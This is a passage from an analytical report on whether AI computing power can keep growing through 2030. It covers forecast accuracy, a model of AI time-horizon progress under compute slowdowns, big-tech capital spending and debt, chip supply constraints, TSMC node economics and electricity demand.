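The table compares the forecasts with what had happened by late 2026. The figures for Pilz and colleagues extend their trends from Colossus in March 2025 to November 2026.

| Forecast | Implied value for late 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, speed of the largest system | 0.9 million H100-equivalents | 1.5 million in the largest data centre |
| Pilz and colleagues, power of the largest system | 950 megawatts | About 1 gigawatt |
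| AI 2027, world total | 34 million H100-equivalents | About 42 million |
| Epoch AI, lead times | OpenAI's spending grows less than 2.2-fold a year | About 3-fold |
| Epoch AI, training compute | Several times the size of Grok 4's run | Unknown |

Pilz and colleagues predicted power almost exactly but underestimated speed, which suggests that the newest chips improved efficiency more than the trend implied. But a data centre is not always a single supercomputer, and the record for the largest data centre rises in jumps. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated from only ten observations that the record had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. When Epoch varied the data to allow for errors, the rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. Epoch also expected no data centre to be much larger than xAI's second Colossus site until the second half of 2027, so Pilz and colleagues' forecast may look too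 high by mid-2027.

These outcomes cover less than two years, in which spending on AI grew very quickly. The forecasts were too cautious for that period, but this is little evidence about 2030, for which the different methods produce much more widely varying forecasts.

### What a slowdown would mean for AI progress

Other researchers use forecasts of computing power to estimate how many AI systems of a particular kind there could be. Epoch AI expects the number of models that exceed 10²⁶ operations, a possible threshold for regulation, to rise from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) uses chip projections to estimate how many AI systems with mind-like traits could exist.

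Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) ask in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* how much AI progress would be delayed if computing power grew more slowly. They measure progress by the time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time a human expert needs for software tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. Between 2019 and 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months.

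In their model, the horizon depends on training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need computing power, E:

growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β) × E^λ

This is the equation that Bloom and colleagues used for chips, with experimental computing power in place of researchers and an exponent for duplicated work. By the same reasoning as for chips, A settles into growing at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research computing, the result is

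growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research computing

γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45, so a tenfold increase in training compute with the same algorithms makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. If γ, λ and β stay constant, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the horizon.

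Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. A single value of γ explained about 91 percent of the variation in horizons within the families, or 95 percent after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. The gains seemed to level off somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider this decisive because they had only two families to compare.

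The slowdown projection uses OpenAI's own forecast of its spending on computing up to 2030, reported in the press in September 2025. It assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate and that operations per dollar keep improving as before. On this path, computing power grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

AI systems would then reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, they would reach it seven years later than on the old trend. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. For example, if growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would arrive a year late, and one due at the start of 2032 would arrive four years late.

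If the gains from training compute level off, the delays are longer. In a version of the model that allows for this, a one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

The results also depend on the assumption that computing power, not research labour, limits how fast algorithms improve. When Whitfill and colleagues included human researchers, halving the growth of computing power still reduced the growth of the horizon by about 45 percent. But their model rules out AI systems speeding up research on algorithms without more chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, argues there is a good chance they could. If so, slower growth in computing power would delay AI progress much less than Whitfill and colleagues calculate.

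## Can AI spending keep the growth going?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) to total $720–740 billion in 2026. Higher spending accounts for more than half of the recent growth in AI computing power. That growth can continue only if companies keep raising their budgets and suppliers can turn the money into working hardware, and by late 2026 there were doubts about both.

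### Spending and revenue

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiled the four companies' forecasts and results:

| | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October | Spent in third quarter | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion | +118% |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | +114% |
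| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | about +30% |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | +80% |

Together they spent over $210 billion in the quarter, 84 percent of their total for 2024. That total was therefore about $250 billion, and reaching $730 billion two years later requires growth of 71 percent a year.

Microsoft lowered its spending forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers of computing capacity were late, not because it wanted less hardware, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Microsoft also expects its spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027, partly because memory and storage cost more, and that part of the increase will buy no extra computing power.

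Revenue is growing quickly too. In the third quarter, Google Cloud's revenue rose 103 percent to $30.7 billion, and revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose 48 percent to $33.2 billion, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Amazon thinks its cloud business can grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. But the AI company Anthropic told prospective investors that its revenue growth had slowed from the second quarter to the third, according to The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech’s strong earnings* (2026).

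Alphabet's accounts allow a rough test of whether the revenue is enough. About 65 percent of its technical investment goes on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest on data centres. If the data centres last 20 years, each quarter's purchases lose about $6.5 billion in value a year, so a full year of purchases at this pace adds $26 billion to annual costs. Google Cloud's revenue grew by about $62 billion at an annual rate. That covers the loss in value, but it also has to cover electricity, staff and interest. The test is rough because much cloud revenue doesn't come from AI, and Alphabet also uses the hardware for its own products.

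The short life of computing equipment also affects the trend, because companies have to keep spending just to maintain the computing power they have. The equipment wears out or becomes obsolete, whereas a denser node remains available once engineers have developed it, even if research stops.

### From cash to debt

The four large cloud companies first paid for AI mostly out of their own cash flow, but that is no longer enough. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) calculates that they and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than the cash their businesses brought in. Only Microsoft brought in enough cash to cover its own purchases. Amazon had the widest gap, generating $42.4 billion and spending $77.3 billion, according to Moltzen's *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*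 (2026).

Companies borrowed to fill the gap. By early December, they had issued more than $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026. The large cloud companies issued $279 billion of this, over 2.5 times their total for 2025. These figures come from Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*, which also shows how differently lenders treat the borrowers. Over three months, the extra interest investors demand over safe bonds rose by a median of 0.15 percentage points for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and by 1.78 points for Oracle. For CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, it rose by 5.57 points, bringing the yield to about 17.5 percent. CoreWeave plans to avoid unsecured borrowing at such rates and expects to pay 7 to 7.5 percent on a loan secured by its Nvidia chips.

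Borrowing at 17.5 percent interest instead of 7.25 percent would cancel about a year of improvement in GPU price-performance. If a company borrows the price of a server and repays it in equal instalments over six years, it pays 21 percent of the price each year at the lower rate and 28 percent at the higher one. That increase of a third is about the same as the annual improvement in GPU price-performance, which has been about 32 percent.

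Parekh (2026) reports in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* that AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. But some lenders are still financing AI. Moltzen reports that just four companies raised $50 billion and another €15 billion in the week from 29 October. The tighter market seems to favour the companies with the largest profits, which also buy the most hardware.

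In a November survey by Bank of America, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies and found none who planned to cut their AI budgets. But that survey ran between May and July, before the trouble in the debt market, and a customer's budget does not commit it to pay for any particular data centre.

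### How long could spending grow at this rate?

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the four companies' budgets for 2026 amount to about 0.6 percent of it. If world output grows 5 percent a year in dollars and spending grows 70 percent, the time until spending reaches a share s of world output is

years = ln(s ÷ 0.6%) ÷ ln(1.7 ÷ 1.05)

The table compares this path with growth of 30 percent a year:

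| | Spending, growing 70% a year | Share of world output | Spending, growing 30% a year | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2027 | $1.2 trillion | 1.0% | $0.9 trillion | 0.8% |
| 2028 | $2.1 trillion | 1.6% | $1.2 trillion | 0.9% |
| 2029 | $3.6 trillion | 2.6% | $1.6 trillion | 1.2% |
| 2030 | $6.1 trillion | 4.2% | $2.1 trillion | 1.4% |

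Nobody knows what share of output is too much to spend on AI. In a chart in Parekh's newsletter, American investment peaked at 2.2 percent of GDP for railways and 1.1 percent for telecoms. If 2.2 percent were the ceiling for the whole world, spending on the faster path would pass it in 2029 and exceed a tenth of world output by 2032. The same chart shows 3.6 percent for the AI build-out. That is more than these four companies' budgets, so it presumably includes other firms or a later peak. The United States may already be investing more in AI, relative to its economy, than it ever did in railways.

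Cash could run short earlier. At an annual rate, the five companies in PYMNTS's count generated about $795 billion from operations and spent about $920 billion. Analysts expect the profits of the largest American technology companies to rise 27 percent in 2027, The Business Times reports. If operating cash grew at that rate while spending grew 70 percent, the gap would widen from about $130 billion to $560 billion after one year and $1.4 trillion after two. The two-year gap is more than twice all the AI-related debt that Reuters counted for 2026. On these assumptions, the companies could probably finance another year at the recent rate, but a third or fourth year would require far more money from lenders and shareholders than they have provided so far.

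Bank of America's estimate for 2027 implies some slowing. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the bank estimates capital expenditure of up to $1.16 trillion and a cash shortfall of about $163 billion. Spending by the four companies would then grow by at most 59 percent, and less if the bank also counted Oracle.

### Packaging, memory and fabs

AI spending can increase computing power only as fast as suppliers can add capacity. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026), a study of the environmental impact of AI video, cites Epoch AI's estimates for four chip designers in 2025. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 90 percent of both the world's advanced packaging and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic chips. Coignion and colleagues copied the figures by hand from a web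 page, so the exact numbers may contain errors, but the contrast is too large to be a copying error.

AI already uses 90 percent of packaging and HBM, so it can take hardly any more from other users, and its supply can grow only as fast as manufacturers expand. Its supply of logic chips could grow about eightfold by displacing phones and ordinary computers, because AI uses only 12 percent of those chips now. If AI's use of logic chips grew 1.7-fold a year and total production stayed flat, AI would be using all of them after four years.

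The reserve has probably shrunk since 2025. Coignion and colleagues expect AI's share to rise considerably as its chips move to 3-nanometre processes. High-performance computing accounted for 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. That category is broader than AI, and a share of revenue isn't a share of chips, so the 68 percent doesn't contradict the 12 percent. But much of TSMC's business no longer comes from phones, which accounted for 21 percent of revenue.

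TSMC is expanding quickly, but its customers' budgets are growing faster. It plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, about a twelfth of what the four cloud companies plan to spend. The average estimate for 2027 is $75 billion, and the Swiss bank UBS expects $90 billion, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), which includes a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October call with investors. Those estimates imply growth of 21 to 45 percent over 2026.

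These budgets also take time to have an effect. A fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output, according to the software company VectorShift's summary of an earlier TSMC call. On that schedule, a fab begun in 2026 would reach full output between 2029 and 2031. TSMC can sometimes move faster. In October 2026 it announced a 3-nanometre fab in the Taiwanese city of Tainan that should start production in the first half of 2028. It is also converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production, which adds capacity sooner than a new fab would.

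When buyers' budgets grow faster than supply, some of the extra money goes to higher prices. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4 percent in the third quarter, up from about 60 percent in 2025, even though starting 2-nanometre production was reducing it. Memory makers have even more power over prices. SK Hynix, a leading maker of HBM, expects memory to stay scarce through 2030. It benefits if customers believe this, because they may then sign longer contracts. Earlier memory shortages also ended well before their fifth year. But AI demand is now taking nearly the whole supply of one kind of memory, which has not happened before.

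### Electricity

New chips can't be used until a data centre has the power to run them. The largest AI data centre of late 2026 runs about 1.5 million H100-equivalents on roughly 1 gigawatt. At the same efficiency, the world's roughly 42 million H100-equivalents would need about 28 gigawatts.

AI computing power has been growing 2.5-fold a year, while operations per watt in leading supercomputers have grown 1.34-fold. Demand for electricity therefore grows by 2.5 ÷ 1.34, or about 1.9-fold a year. Four more years at that rate would bring it to about 340 gigawatts in late 2030, roughly two-thirds of average US electricity use today. If computing power grew 1.7-fold a year instead, AI would need about 70 gigawatts in late 2030, which would still require building the equivalent of dozens of large power stations in four years.

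Evidence on whether the power supply is keeping up is mixed. TSMC said in October that it had sent its own staff to check on construction and electricity at American data centres, and that cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC has good reason to check, because it would be left with empty fabs if they weren't, but it also has reason to reassure investors. Reuters reports that late power transmission pushed the opening of one Chicago data centre into 2028, and that S&P then downgraded its bonds. One project is weak evidence about the average, but its lenders now bear the risk of a late grid connection, and other lenders will charge for that risk.

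### Who pays for a new node?

Buyers of computers and phones helped pay for new nodes because each new model had to be better than the last. AI companies mainly want more total computing, which they can get by buying more of the chips that already exist.

Nvidia has not usually been among the first customers for a node. TSMC started volume production at 7 nanometres in 2018, and Nvidia used that node for the A100 in 2020. TSMC followed with 5 nanometres in 2020, and Nvidia used refined versions of that node for the H100 in 2022 and the B200 in 2024.

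Part of the reason is chip size. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of chips without one is

yield = e^(−area × defects per area)

Early in the life of a node, there might be 0.5 defects per square centimetre. A phone processor of 1 square centimetre then has a yield of 61 percent, but a GPU chip of 8 square centimetres has a yield of 2 percent. Once the manufacturer has cut defects to 0.1 per square centimetre, the yields rise to 90 and 45 percent. GPU designers can rescue many faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts, but a new node still suits small chips better. The manufacturer can therefore sell phone chips while it learns to reduce defects.

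TSMC's recent decisions fit this pattern. Its 2-nanometre node provided 8 percent of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3 percent the quarter before, and the company attributes demand for it to smartphones, AI and other high-performance computing. AI demand has changed TSMC's behaviour most at the 3-nanometre node, which provided 33 percent. The company said it normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target, but it is now building several more 3-nanometre fabs. VectorShift's summary names AI and other high-performance computing as the main source of demand for the node.

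AI still helps pay for new nodes, because TSMC can invest its profits from 3-nanometre chips in the next process. The company says more customers are taking part in developing A14 than did at the same stage of N2, and it expects A14 to become a larger node. It also plans to more than double its N2 capacity in 2027. A chip maker that expects AI companies to buy from a node for many years can justify investing more in developing it, even if phone makers use it first.

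But this money has not brought forward the next step, A14, which is still due in 2028, as it was before the spending surge of 2026. The company also does not plan to rush the adoption of high-NA EUV machines. It expects to adopt them in 2030, when it thinks they will be mature and cheap enough. AI spending is therefore increasing wafer production faster than transistor density.

A shortage of electricity could change this. N2P uses 36 percent less power than N3E, so a data centre that can't get more power could run up to 1.56 times as much logic on the same supply, and its owner might pay a high price for the newer node. The gain would be smaller in practice because memory and networking also use power.

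### Slower growth from 2027 or room until 2030?

The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series of essays on AI and computing power, expects appreciable slowing from 2027. Part of his case is that AI companies can't keep expanding reinforcement learning as cheaply as they did at first. This method, which rewards a model for solving practice problems, has driven recent improvements, and it initially used little computing. If it makes up 1 percent of a training run, a tenfold increase adds 9 percent to the total. Once it makes up half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. If each improvement costs that much more, buyers may not keep raising their budgets at the old rate.

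This argument concerns AI models more than hardware, and better algorithms could weaken it. Demand can also grow without better models if existing ones become cheaper to run. Meta expects to make its Muse models over ten times as cost-efficient within a year. According to ynet, Alphabet's models process four times as much text and other data per minute as a year earlier. Both figures come from companies that need to justify their spending, but the cloud revenues suggest at least some of the demand is real.

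Epoch AI's studies of supply found that the industry could probably overcome the physical bottlenecks up to 2030, and buyers have since signed contracts that make a sudden stop less likely. Fitzgerald reports that Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, over four times its capital expenditure for 2026. Meta raised its commitments to $825 billion in October. Such contracts run for years and also cover things like energy, so they don't show how much hardware the companies will buy in any one year. The contracts would also make a collapse in demand more expensive. The research firm Gartner estimates that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could lose value by 2030 if revenue falls short of expectations.

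Neither regulation nor the AI companies' voluntary pauses in training had visibly reduced hardware orders by early December 2026. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* describes investors' fears, after the Democrats won the November midterm elections, that tougher rules would slow data-centre construction. But the large cloud companies had not cut their plans in response.

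The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because growth can slow sharply and still be fast. If spending and the computing power bought per dollar each rose 30 percent a year, annual purchases of computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year. Purchases in 2030 would then be about 8 times those of 2026, compared with 39 times at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year. Slower growth would keep the four companies' spending below the railways' peak share of GDP and require far less electricity. OpenAI also projects that its computing power will grow more slowly after 2028. Given the gap between spending and cash flow, a slowdown from about 2028 seems more likely than three or four more years at the recent rate.
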